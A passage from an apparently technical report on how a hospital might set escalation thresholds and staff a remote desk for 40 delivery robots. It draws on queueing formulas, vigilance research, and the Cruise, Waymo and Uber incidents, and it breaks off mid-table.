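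The hospital could similarly set a limit, α, on how often its robots act alone in cases that need a person. With m examples of such cases, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉. If that position is higher than m, the robot may never act alone. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 examples, and a limit of 1% requires at least 99. If ten such cases occurred a day, the hospital could collect 99 in ten days, provided that somebody also found the ones for which no robot had called. Collecting even 19 examples of one particular kind of emergency could take years. The guarantee still holds only if new cases resemble the old ones.

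Other work tries to avoid unnecessary calls. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) explains that poor scores leave too many options in the set, which makes a robot ask too often. Its method separates the question of what the person wants from the question of how likely each behaviour is given that intention. This made the model less overconfident when the robot could not do the task, and the robot also asked for help less often.

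The remaining improvements concern robots that act continuously instead of choosing from a short list. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) bases the threshold for calling an expert on the success of complete task runs, because one doubtful movement can cause a failure much later. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a separate model to use changes in the robot's uncertainty over time to recognise when the robot needs help. The model was most reliable when the training data had detailed labels, which take people a lot of work to produce. *INSIGHT* found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline.

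### An experiment with ten people and three robots

A robot can also call a person because a situation is unfamiliar or because it is unlikely to finish its task. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) combined both reasons in a method for robots that learn from human corrections. To measure novelty, they trained several copies of the robot's software on different samples of a person's demonstrations and compared the actions the copies proposed. The more the copies disagreed, the less familiar the situation. To measure risk, they estimated the robot's chance of completing the task and subtracted it from 1. A robot that had wedged a ring against the side of a peg was in a familiar situation but still needed help.

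The thresholds depend on how often the supervisor accepts calls. If the supervisor accepts them in 1% of time steps, each threshold is set so that 1% of the robot's earlier situations exceeded it.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots that each had to thread a ring over a peg. With three of the four methods, the robots called for help, and the participants played a card-matching game between calls. With the fourth, HG-DAgger, the participants watched all three robots continuously and decided when to step in. The figures are averages per session.

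| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person | 10.6 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | The robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | The robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | The robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people completed more tasks than when they watched all the time, and had attention left for the card game. With SafeDAgger, which called almost three times as often, they did worse than with continuous watching. Whether supervision by escalation is better than watching therefore depends on whether the robots call at the right moments. The study had only ten participants, and a missed call led only to a failed attempt, so it doesn't show that escalation is as safe as watching when someone could get hurt.

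The budget would be easy to apply in the hospital, since 1% of 48,000 decisions is 480 calls a day. But two triggers together can exceed it. In a simulated test with one robot, novelty caused calls in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%, almost double the 1% target in total. A budget also sets only how often the robots call, not how many dangerous cases they miss. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are available. In a hospital, the robots would then call for help on fewer warning signs during the night shift, when patients also fall. Running fewer robots when few operators are available is safer.

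### Setting the hospital's threshold

The example fleet makes 2,000 decisions an hour, or 48,000 a day. Suppose that 10 of them need a person, that the robots call in 95% of these cases, and that they also call in 1% of the others:

- Real calls: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- False calls: 47,990 × 0.01 ≈ 480 a day
- Missed cases: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a day, or one every two days

The desk receives about 490 calls a day, and only 2% need a person. A detector that correctly clears 99% of harmless cases still produces mostly false calls, because there are almost 4,800 harmless cases for every serious one.

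The hospital can make the robots call at a lower or higher level of doubt. For the table below, we assume that the robots' doubt follows a bell curve in harmless cases and another, equally wide, in serious cases. We can then calculate the other two rows from the middle one.

| Threshold | Serious cases caught | False-call rate | Calls a day | Share of real calls | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
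| Stricter: calls at slight doubt | 99% | 5% | about 2,410 | 0.4% | 1 in ten days |
| As above | 95% | 1% | about 490 | 2% | 1 in two days |
| Looser: calls only at strong doubt | 81% | 0.1% | about 56 | 14% | almost 2 a day |

Moving from the looser threshold to the middle one adds about 310 false calls for each extra serious case caught, and moving from the middle one to the stricter one adds about 4,800. At the stricter setting, the desk would get a call every 36 seconds. This setting might not be safer, because real calls would wait behind false ones and supervisors might stop taking calls seriously.

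Improving the detector helps more than changing the threshold. To catch 95% of serious cases and have half of their calls be real, the robots would have to limit false calls to about one in 5,000 harmless cases, a fiftieth of the assumed rate.

The hospital can also set different thresholds for different decisions. It already requires a call after every contact, and it can accept more misses where the worst outcome is a late lunch.

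The calculation treats the missed cases as random, but they may all be of one kind. If the robots can't recognise a patient who has slid halfway out of a wheelchair, all 40 will miss every such patient while catching nearly everything else. The desk wouldn't see this in its call statistics, which contain only the calls the robots made.

### When a robot recognises the wrong situation

A robot's catalogue can't list every situation that arises in a hospital. If the robot recognises that a situation is unlisted, it can call a person. An unlisted situation that resembles a listed one is more dangerous, because the robot carries out the listed response without calling anyone.

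Suppose the catalogue contains "Laundry on the floor: pass slowly if there is room" and "Person on the floor: stop, announce, call". A patient has collapsed and pulled a blanket over himself. The robot's software scores "laundry" at 0.93 and "person" at 0.04. None of the four triggers leads to a call:

- The event is on the list, but under the wrong entry.
- The robot is in an approved corridor at an approved speed.
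- Its confidence is high. With the threshold of 0.2 from the earlier example, only one option remains.
- It makes good progress past the patient.

Halving the threshold to 0.1 would change nothing. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", lets a model indicate that nothing fits, but only if the model gives that option enough weight. The robot's log would show a successful delivery, and a nurse might find the patient ten minutes later without knowing that a robot had passed.

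### What Cruise's car classified

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 followed this pattern. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed it in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Times in this timeline are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The robotaxi detects the woman and correctly classifies her as a pedestrian |
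| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at about 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
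| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

The pedestrian had walked into the crossing against a red signal and paused in front of the Nissan. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but its route planning didn't account for one. To avoid hitting her, the robotaxi would have had to start braking by the time she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well.

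She was lying mostly out of view of the lidar, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on. Only one raised leg was visible, pointing towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and registered a side collision. The listed response to a side collision was to pull over into the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.

After a collision, the software treats people the same as all other objects except vehicles, so poor recognition of her as a person did not affect that decision. A better pedestrian classifier alone might therefore not have kept the car still. A hospital that tests only whether its robots recognise a person should also test whether they detect a person underneath them.

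The car did not need to pull over, because it was already in the outermost lane, where its response required it to be. A second error, in its map, put the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. While the car was moving, the software briefly detected the woman's legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned differently from the others. About four seconds after the car began to pull over, the accumulated difference made the software treat the car as faulty. This wheel check helped the woman more than the collision-detection software did. At an internal meeting, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because such cars would otherwise look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

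Remote staff, like an attentive driver in the car, could have known that something was wrong. According to an employee's interview notes, one remote operator said you could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. The lawyers who investigated Cruise's conduct couldn't interview either operator to verify this. Koopman points out that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning.

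The car started moving again before anyone could react, so that knowledge could have made a difference only if a rule had kept the car stopped until someone answered.

Every copy of the software had the same gap. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected units, produced over two years, and describes a problem that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise paused its driverless cars on 26 October. If one of the hospital's 40 robots misses an escalation, the other 39 will probably make the same mistake, so the hospital should decide in advance who can halt them all.

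### How well robot models recognise hazards

Better AI models will reduce these errors. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models can identify injury risks, stay within the limits of a particular robot body, and detect danger developing in a video. Eide and Holt report that every major model tested broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to account for the robot's limits, physics and camera images together. Those models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

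Two of the weaknesses ASIMOV-2.0 found matter for the hospital whatever the current scores are. Models understood danger better in text than in video, so a supplier's good answers to written questions don't show what its robots notice in a corridor. Smaller models that run on the robot also did worse than large models in a data centre. A robot that depends on a large model may therefore get worse at recognising hazards when its connection fails, which is also when it can't call the desk.

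Among more recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 seldom missed a necessary call in the EmbodiSafety tests, but its rate of unnecessary calls was 22.2%. At that rate, 500 harmless anomalies a day would add 111 calls to the desk's load.

Google DeepMind added a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. Eide and Holt caution that a good score applies only to situations like those in the test, and that such tests don't capture sensor errors or several small disturbances adding up. In Cruise's case, a hidden body and a map error combined.

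### Remedies and their limits

A novelty detector can call a person even when the classifier is confident, because it checks whether the input resembles the training data. In the simulated ring task with human help, robots using the full ThriftyDAgger method succeeded in all 20 trials. Without the novelty measure, they succeeded in only 12. But copies of a program that learned from the same demonstrations can make the same mistake, and all of them may take the patient under the blanket for ordinary laundry. Unfamiliar things are also often harmless, so the detector may make many false calls when a ward puts up its Christmas decorations.

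Another remedy is to have the robot stop and call a person whenever it doesn't recognise a situation. This doesn't help when the robot classifies a situation wrongly. Cruise's software had classified its situation, so a rule for unknown situations wouldn't have applied.

The default works better if it depends on a simple condition the robot can detect reliably. One such default is the hospital's rule that only the desk may release a robot after contact, provided the robot keeps a record of the contact until the desk releases it. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Cruise's car had in effect lost the information that it had just run over a presumed pedestrian when it began to pull over. The hospital's rule leads to some extra calls after harmless bumps.

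Independent protective functions limit the damage when the planner is wrong. *Safe-SDL* places a filter between the AI's commands and the motors. If a command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, it substitutes the safe command that is closest to it. For a delivery robot approaching a stationary obstacle, the filter could apply this limit:

highest speed = 0.5 × (distance to the obstacle − 0.5 m)

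At 6 metres from an obstacle, the formula allows 2.75 metres per second, so the robot's normal 1.2 metres per second is safe. At 2 metres it allows 0.75 metres per second, and at half a metre the robot must stand still. The limit is the same whether the planner classifies the obstacle as laundry or a patient.

The filter depends on an accurate measurement of the distance. If it uses the same camera software as the planner and that software overlooks the patient, both will fail, so the filter should have its own sensor. Even then, it prevents collisions but not missed calls, because a robot that keeps a safe distance from a collapsed patient may still drive on without telling anyone.

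Narrower operating conditions reduce the number of situations the catalogue has to cover. The hospital could keep robots out of the emergency department, where patients lie on trolleys in the corridors and relatives sit on the floor, or allow them there only with someone watching live. It could also close a ward to robots while decorations are being put up. To follow these limits, the robot needs only its location and the time, and doesn't have to recognise the difficult situation itself. The robots would make fewer deliveries, and some surprises would remain, because a patient can collapse under a blanket in even the quietest corridor.

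## How many machines one person can supervise

A call helps only if a supervisor is free to take it. At the middle threshold from the last section, the hospital's 40 robots make about 20 calls an hour. We assume each call takes a supervisor four minutes on average. The supervisor sends the first command about 15 seconds after opening the call, then watches the robot move off, talks to the ward and records the handover.

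### Fan-out

Researchers in human–robot interaction use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can look after. A simple estimate needs only two times:

fan-out = (time a robot runs unaided + time an intervention takes) ÷ time an intervention takes

If 40 robots make 20 calls an hour, each robot calls once every 120 minutes. It runs unaided for 116 of those minutes and needs a supervisor for 4, so the fan-out is 120 ÷ 4 = 30. By this estimate, 40 robots need 1.33 supervisors, and the hospital would round up to two.

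Calls arrive at random, whereas the fan-out estimate assumes that each one starts when the last one ends. At 20 calls an hour, the chance that at least one more call arrives during any given four minutes is 74%. A supervisor with exactly 30 robots has no spare time to catch up, so every delay carries over to the next call and the queue keeps growing. Fan-out is therefore the number of robots at which supervision breaks down, and a supervisor who has to answer promptly must stay well below it.

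Averages over a whole day are misleading in the same way. An average of 20 calls an hour could mean 40 during the morning round of meals and medicines and 10 at night, and the desk needs enough people for the morning. Fan-out, like Kugele and colleagues' α, goes up when robots fail to call.

### How long a call waits

*SARC* calculates the wait with Erlang C, a formula from telephone engineering. It needs three numbers: the calls that arrive per hour (λ), the calls that one supervisor can finish per hour (μ), and the number of supervisors (c). Dividing λ by μ gives the workload a, which is the number of supervisors the calls would keep busy all the time. The chance that a call has to wait is

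P = B ÷ (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

B = (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

and the average wait over all calls is

W = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

For three supervisors at the hospital's desk, the steps are:

1. One supervisor finishes 60 ÷ 4 = 15 calls an hour, so a = 20 ÷ 15 = 1.333.
2. A = 1 + 1.333 + 0.889 = 3.222.
3. B = (1.333³ ÷ 6) × 3 ÷ (3 − 1.333) = 0.395 × 1.8 = 0.711.
4. P = 0.711 ÷ 3.933 = 0.181, so 18% of calls have to wait.
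5. W = 0.181 ÷ (45 − 20) = 0.0072 hours, or 26 seconds.

The share of calls that wait longer than a time t is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t). For one minute, that is 0.181 × e^(−25/60), or 12%.

| Calls an hour | Supervisors | Share of time each is busy | Average wait | Calls that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 67% | 3.2 minutes | 45% |
| 20 | 3 | 44% | 26 seconds | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 33% | 5 seconds | 3% |
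| 40 | 3 | 89% | 9.6 minutes | 73% |
| 40 | 4 | 67% | 68 seconds | 27% |
| 60 | 3 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

With the two supervisors that fan-out suggested, callers would wait 3.2 minutes on average. A third supervisor cuts this to 26 seconds, which is the queueing time in the hospital's 47-second response. The wait stays short because the three supervisors are idle for more than half of their shift. If a manager cuts a post to reduce that idle time, or one of the three takes a break, the average wait returns to 3.2 minutes. Keeping three people at the desk around the clock takes 504 hours a week, which requires 15 employees at 35 hours each, before holidays and sickness.

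If calls double, the wait with three supervisors becomes 22 times as long. If they triple, 60 calls arrive each hour and the supervisors can finish only 45, so the backlog grows by 15 calls an hour. The formula assumes an endless supply of callers, but a waiting robot makes no further calls, so the hospital's queue would stop growing once much of the fleet was waiting.

The same figures show how far below its theoretical limit a desk has to stay to keep waits short. For three supervisors with a fan-out of 30 each, that limit is 90 robots, which make 45 calls an hour, the most the desk can finish. The average wait is 54 seconds with 50 robots, 1.8 minutes with 60, and 9.6 minutes with 80.

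T_MR depends on the slow answers. With three supervisors, one call in a hundred waits about seven minutes or longer. At 20 calls an hour, that happens about once every five hours. A hospital that wants T_MR to hold for 99% of its calls must plan for more than seven minutes. With a fourth supervisor, it must plan for a little under three minutes.

### When a request expires

*SARC* requires the average wait to be shorter than the reversibility window, the time in which someone can still undo the action. In its main example, a software agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more. The order waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system refuses it if nobody has decided by then. *SARC* rejects approving by default because that would remove human oversight when operators are busiest.

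A condition on the average wait is too weak, though. Suppose a call from one of the hospital's robots also expires after ten minutes without an answer, and the robot then stays where it is. Two supervisors pass *SARC*'s test easily, with an average wait of 3.2 minutes. Yet about 10% of calls would expire, or two an hour, and each would probably end with a porter walking to the robot. With three supervisors, 0.3% would expire, which is one or two a day. The hospital should therefore limit the share of calls that expire, for example to 1%, and calculate the number of supervisors from that limit.

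If the wait is too long, *SARC* offers four options: adding operators, changing the trigger for calls, banning the action outright, or refusing it automatically. Changing the trigger can backfire. A robot that calls earlier gives the supervisor more time, but it also calls more often, and near full capacity a few extra calls make the queue much longer. *SARC* therefore requires that the trigger and the staffing be set together.

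It also argues that an overloaded desk can gain more from halving its calls than from hiring. The hospital's figures support this for one extra supervisor but not for two. At 40 calls an hour, adding a fourth supervisor reduces the average wait from 9.6 minutes to 68 seconds, while halving the calls reduces it to 26 seconds. Adding a fifth supervisor as well would reduce it to 17 seconds. A robot can avoid some calls by planning routes around the places that cause them, such as a corridor full of builders' equipment. Setting it to call less often when it is in doubt would also shorten the queue, but would lead to missed escalations.

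### One cause, many calls

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently. A power cut violates that assumption, because every robot near a stopped lift or a closed fire door may call within the same minute.

Suppose a power cut stops all 40 hospital robots at once and each needs four minutes of a supervisor's time. Three supervisors answer three robots immediately, three more after four minutes, and so on. The last robot waits 52 minutes, and the average wait is about 25. If a robot can safely stay in its fallback state for only ten minutes, the supervisors reach nine robots in time and the other 31 too late. One such event a month would add 0.3% to the month's 14,400 calls, so it would barely change the average the hospital uses to set staffing.

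Waymo's robotaxis sent a backlog of requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights during the San Francisco power cut on Saturday, 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers were without power and described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo adds that police had to direct traffic by hand and that the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. The power cut therefore also occupied or kept away many of the people who might have helped a stranded car. In a hospital during a power cut, the porters who could free a robot would be carrying patients and supplies up the stairs.

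According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the confirmation requests were a precaution from the early stages of deployment and had worked well in smaller outages. They probably stopped working because the number of requests depends on how many cars are inside the blacked-out area. If a company has ten times as many cars per square mile and the outage covers ten times the area, a hundred times as many cars meet dark signals. A support team that has grown tenfold with the fleet then has only a tenth of the people it needs. A rule for calling a person therefore needs to be recalculated whenever the fleet grows, even if it has never caused trouble.

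Two more shared causes stopped groups of Waymo cars in 2026. On 4 July, holiday gridlock trapped cars in San Francisco until some ran out of battery, and they blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). On 18 November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). As the July case shows, a robot that waits too long for help in a fallback state may be unable to move when help arrives.

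Software faults are another shared cause, and unlike bad weather they can't be forecast. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites operating experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main concern among shared-cause failures is a fault present in every identical copy of the software. The established defence is to use systems of different designs. A hospital can hardly buy 40 different robots, but it can install an update on four of its robots first and wait a few days before updating the rest. If the update makes robots call ten times as often, those four add 18 calls an hour to the desk's usual 20, whereas updating all 40 at once would add 180.

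### Evidence from the field

The most ambitious test of how many robots one person can supervise comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied its last field exercise, held in November 2021 at an Army site for urban training. Two trained commanders took turns directing a swarm of about 100 small drones and ground vehicles. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, had no direct view of the site, and gave orders such as to survey the outside of a building. Software chose suitable vehicles for each order, the vehicles found their own way, and other drones automatically replaced those with low batteries.

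The researchers continuously estimated the commanders' workload from measurements of mental, physical, speech and hearing load and modelled values for visual load. The estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates were above it. According to Oregon State University (2024), each overload lasted only a few minutes, and the commanders still completed their missions. ZME Science reports that overload often came more from having to invent new tactics or reconsider who did what than from the number of robots.

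Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy 100 robots. The evidence is good for missions of the kind they studied, though it comes from only two people. The finding doesn't transfer easily to a person supervising hospital robots from a desk. In the exercise, the commander gave one order to many vehicles, while a hospital robot's call for help usually concerns that robot and the patient in front of it. The exercise also used printed markers in place of civilians and enemies. Losing a few minutes there delayed a mission, but a person trapped under a hospital robot can't wait that long for help.

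A claim that one person supervises many robots can leave out the rest of the crew. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its work among five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander planned the mission but didn't directly command the swarm. Similarly, a hospital that counts only the people at its desk leaves out the porters who fetch stuck robots and the technicians who repair them.

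Delivery robots in Seoul are closer to the worked example. The food-delivery platform Baemin runs just over 20 of them for 14 hours a day, and they cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their February 2025 level. Woowa Brothers, the company that runs the robots, attributes the gains to a change in monitoring. Its staff used to watch every robot continuously, but now the system assigns them a task only when a robot needs help, which is in effect a move from A2 to A3. Each operator looked after two or three robots at the launch, more than ten by April 2026 and more than 20 now, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026).

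These are a company's figures about its own service, but the trend is plausible, since the fleet now covers more than 7,000 kilometres a month. The fleet has only about 20 robots, so one operator for 20 already covers all of them, and the ratio doesn't show whether the same person could manage 40. The 99.2% is also unsuitable for planning staffing because it measures distance, and a robot that waits at a kerb for ten minutes for an answer adds none. Treating it as a share of time would give a fan-out of 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125, about six times the company's ratio. Anyone who wants to copy the arrangement needs to know how many calls arrive in the busiest hour and how many minutes each one takes.

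| Setting | Machines per person | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-threading robots (Hoque and colleagues) | 3 | Simulation; a missed call caused only a failed attempt |
| Ships with a shore control room (Rødseth and Wennersberg) | At most 6 | An assumption, with back-office colleagues for complicated incidents |
| The example hospital | About 13 | An assumption, calculated for 20 calls an hour |
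| Seoul delivery robots (Lee) | More than 20 | The ratio covers the whole fleet, so it isn't a tested limit |
| OFFSET (Adams and colleagues) | About 100 | Orders to groups, two trained commanders, no public |

### The people on the ward

None of these ratios includes the staff who load and unload the robots. Two simulation studies from Poland, based on 33,079 real transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg, show how much work that can be. The researchers had to assume the delivery contents, deadlines and staffing, so the results are better evidence of how the problem arises than of its size in any one hospital.

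In the first simulation, from *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026), the same transport workers carried goods and helped the robots. Someone had to load each robot, receive the goods, clean the robot after some trips and rescue it after the 2% of missions that failed. Adding two robots raised the share of late deliveries from 6.6% to 7.0%, and of late urgent deliveries from 3.8% to 4.6%. With four robots, the shares were 7.4% and 5.4%. The robots took over some journeys, but each required 50 to 60 minutes of staff time a day. At 50 minutes each, the example hospital's 40 robots would need about 33 hours of help a day on the wards, in addition to the 72 hours at the desk. This is a rough estimate, because the simulated robots and their deliveries differ from the hospital's.

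The second study, Siwek and Świetlicka's *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), examined when robots need people. A dispatch program forecast the consequences of each delivery, including the staff time a robot would need, and sent a robot if that reduced the expected delays. It mostly sent robots when the queue for human transport was long. Where transport workers helped the robots, 46% of robot missions therefore began when no worker was free, compared with 18% when the program sent about as many robots at random times. Robots waited an average of 6.3 minutes for someone to come.

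Erlang C would miss this effect, because it assumes that calls arrive at the same rate whether or not the staff are busy. A hospital that sends out more robots whenever its porters are overworked will get more calls when they are already struggling to keep up. In the simulation, the remedy was to let the program send a robot only if workers were free to load and receive it. This cut calls from 6.5 to 3.6 a day and reduced delays, mainly because the program then used robots less. Deliveries by people alone still had the shortest delays on average. The balance may differ with 40 robots and a remote desk, but the hospital could easily adopt the same rule and also require that a supervisor be free before a robot leaves.

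### When the desk can't keep up

Extra supervisors help more in a busy hour than when the whole fleet stops. If calls triple to 60 an hour, three supervisors fall behind by about five calls in 20 minutes. If two trained colleagues then join them, the five can finish 75 calls an hour and clear the backlog in another 20 minutes. But if all 40 robots stop, even immediately doubling the number of supervisors to six would leave 22 robots waiting for an answer after ten minutes, and the last would wait 24 minutes.

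Taking urgent calls first protects the people in most danger and requires no extra supervisors. Suppose calls double to 40 an hour, and 4 of them concern contact with a person or someone on the floor. If three supervisors take calls in order of arrival, the average wait is 9.6 minutes. If they take the four urgent calls first, those wait 70 seconds on average and the others 10.5 minutes. Urgent calls still wait because each supervisor finishes the current call before taking the next. If supervisors may put a routine call on hold, the wait for urgent calls almost disappears.

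The hospital could rank its calls like this:

1. Contact with a person, or a person on the floor.
2. A robot that blocks a fire door, a lift or the way to the operating theatres.
3. All other calls, starting with the robot that can safely wait for the shortest time.

The ranking should depend on simple signals, such as the contact strip and the robot's position on the map. If it depended on the robot's own classification of the situation, a robot that misclassified a trapped patient as a bag of laundry would go to the back of the queue.

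When many calls have the same cause, one answer may be enough. Smart Cities Dive reports that after the power cut, Waymo began updating its whole fleet to give the cars more context about regional outages. The hospital's desk could tell all robots at once that the lifts in one building are out of order. This would save dozens of calls, but a wrong message would mislead 40 robots instead of one. Shared messages should therefore only restrict what robots do, for instance by closing a lift, while permission to move should be given to each robot separately.

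If calls still exceed the desk's capacity, the hospital has to run fewer robots. When each robot calls twice as often as usual, parking 20 of the 40 brings the desk back to 20 calls an hour and the wait back to 26 seconds. Slowing the robots also helps. A robot at half speed makes as many calls per delivery as before but about half as many per hour, because it meets doorways and people less often. The system should make these changes automatically, because supervisors with a long queue have no time to manage the fleet. For example, it could stop robots from starting new deliveries once any call has waited more than a minute. Such a rule needs up-to-date information. In Siwek and Świetlicka's second simulation, the gate rarely stopped a robot when reports on the staff arrived ten minutes late.

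It is best to park robots before trouble starts. Waymo had tracked the November storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled, but the smaller fleet left fewer cars to get stuck. The hospital can do the same before a planned lift repair or a test of its emergency power. Parked robots should stand near their chargers so they don't run flat, as the cars did in July. They should return to work in groups, with each group leaving only when the desk has no open calls, because 40 robots restarting together could fill the queue again.

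## Keeping supervisors alert and competent when real hazards are rare

A well-staffed desk answers quickly, but each supervisor sees few real hazards. In the example hospital, the three supervisors on duty each get about 53 calls in an eight-hour shift, or one every nine minutes. Only 2% of calls need a person, so about one of the 53 is real, and roughly one shift in three has none at all. The worst cases are much rarer. If we assume the fleet traps or injures someone twice a year, each of the desk's 15 employees would take such a call about once every seven and a half years.

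The rarity of real hazards causes two problems. If supervisors get few calls overall, they have little to do, their attention drifts, and they are unprepared when a call suddenly comes. This can happen to someone who watches a robot live at A2 in the hospital's new wing, or to the night shift if better software cuts the calls to a handful. Supervisors who get many calls, few of which matter, stay busy but learn that "continue" is nearly always the right answer. At the hospital's desk, someone who approved every call without looking would be right 98% of the time.

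### How attention fades on a quiet watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more signals from German submarines the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated the task in a laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how people watched a clock-like hand move in steps for two hours and had to report an occasional double jump. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for designers of armoured vehicles, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In many later studies, at least half of the final loss came within the first 15 minutes.

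Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so reminders to stay alert are unlikely to help much in a hospital.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a hazard from a harmless event, or they may want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by measuring sensitivity, d′:

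d′ = z(share of hazards reported) − z(share of harmless events reported)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose a supervisor watching a robot live stops it in 90% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Half an hour later, the supervisor stops it in only 80% of dangerous situations. If unnecessary stops have fallen to about 4%, d′ hasn't changed, and the supervisor has only become more reluctant to act. If unnecessary stops are still at 10%, d′ has fallen to 2.12, and the supervisor has become worse at telling dangerous situations from harmless ones. Making it easier to stop a robot without blame could reduce reluctance, but it wouldn't restore that ability.

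Experiments since 1963 have supported both explanations. Klein and Feltmate describe reviews from the 1970s that attributed most of the decline to reluctance, and a 1995 analysis of 42 studies that found lower sensitivity in a wide variety of tasks. They add a third explanation, that people look away or daydream. Someone who isn't looking reports neither hazards nor false alarms, so in the statistics these lapses can resemble a mixture of the other two causes. One later study found evidence for all three, but according to Hemmerich and colleagues, follow-up studies with the same method confirmed only reluctance and lapses. If lapses are the main problem, an alarm that makes the supervisor look up might help, but a sharper picture won't.

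Performance doesn't always decline over a shift. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that it fell from the first signal in an experiment with three displays, but declined little or not at all over several hours in others with 6 to 36 sources. People in those longer-lasting cases still missed many signals, so supervisors whose performance stays steady may still be performing poorly.

Supervisors who watch several robots also differ in where they look. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked people's eyes while they watched two robots on six video feeds, then replayed the recording and asked them why their gaze had moved. Participants shared some gaze patterns and differed in others. The researchers imagine using their tool in a hospital, where a robot on a routine errand shouldn't draw attention away from one doing something risky. They evaluated gaze patterns and usability,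 so the study doesn't show whether using the tool this way would prevent a missed hazard.

Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that one operator shouldn't continuously monitor a single ship on which nothing happens most of the time. This is a good argument for A3 over A2 if the machine detects when it needs to call the operator. If it doesn't, somebody has to keep watch despite the limits of human attention.

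### The operator in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch and step in, as at A2. This timeline follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

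| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects the woman, but never classifies her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the woman in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an imminent collision but holds back the brakes for one second |
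| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | She begins to steer |

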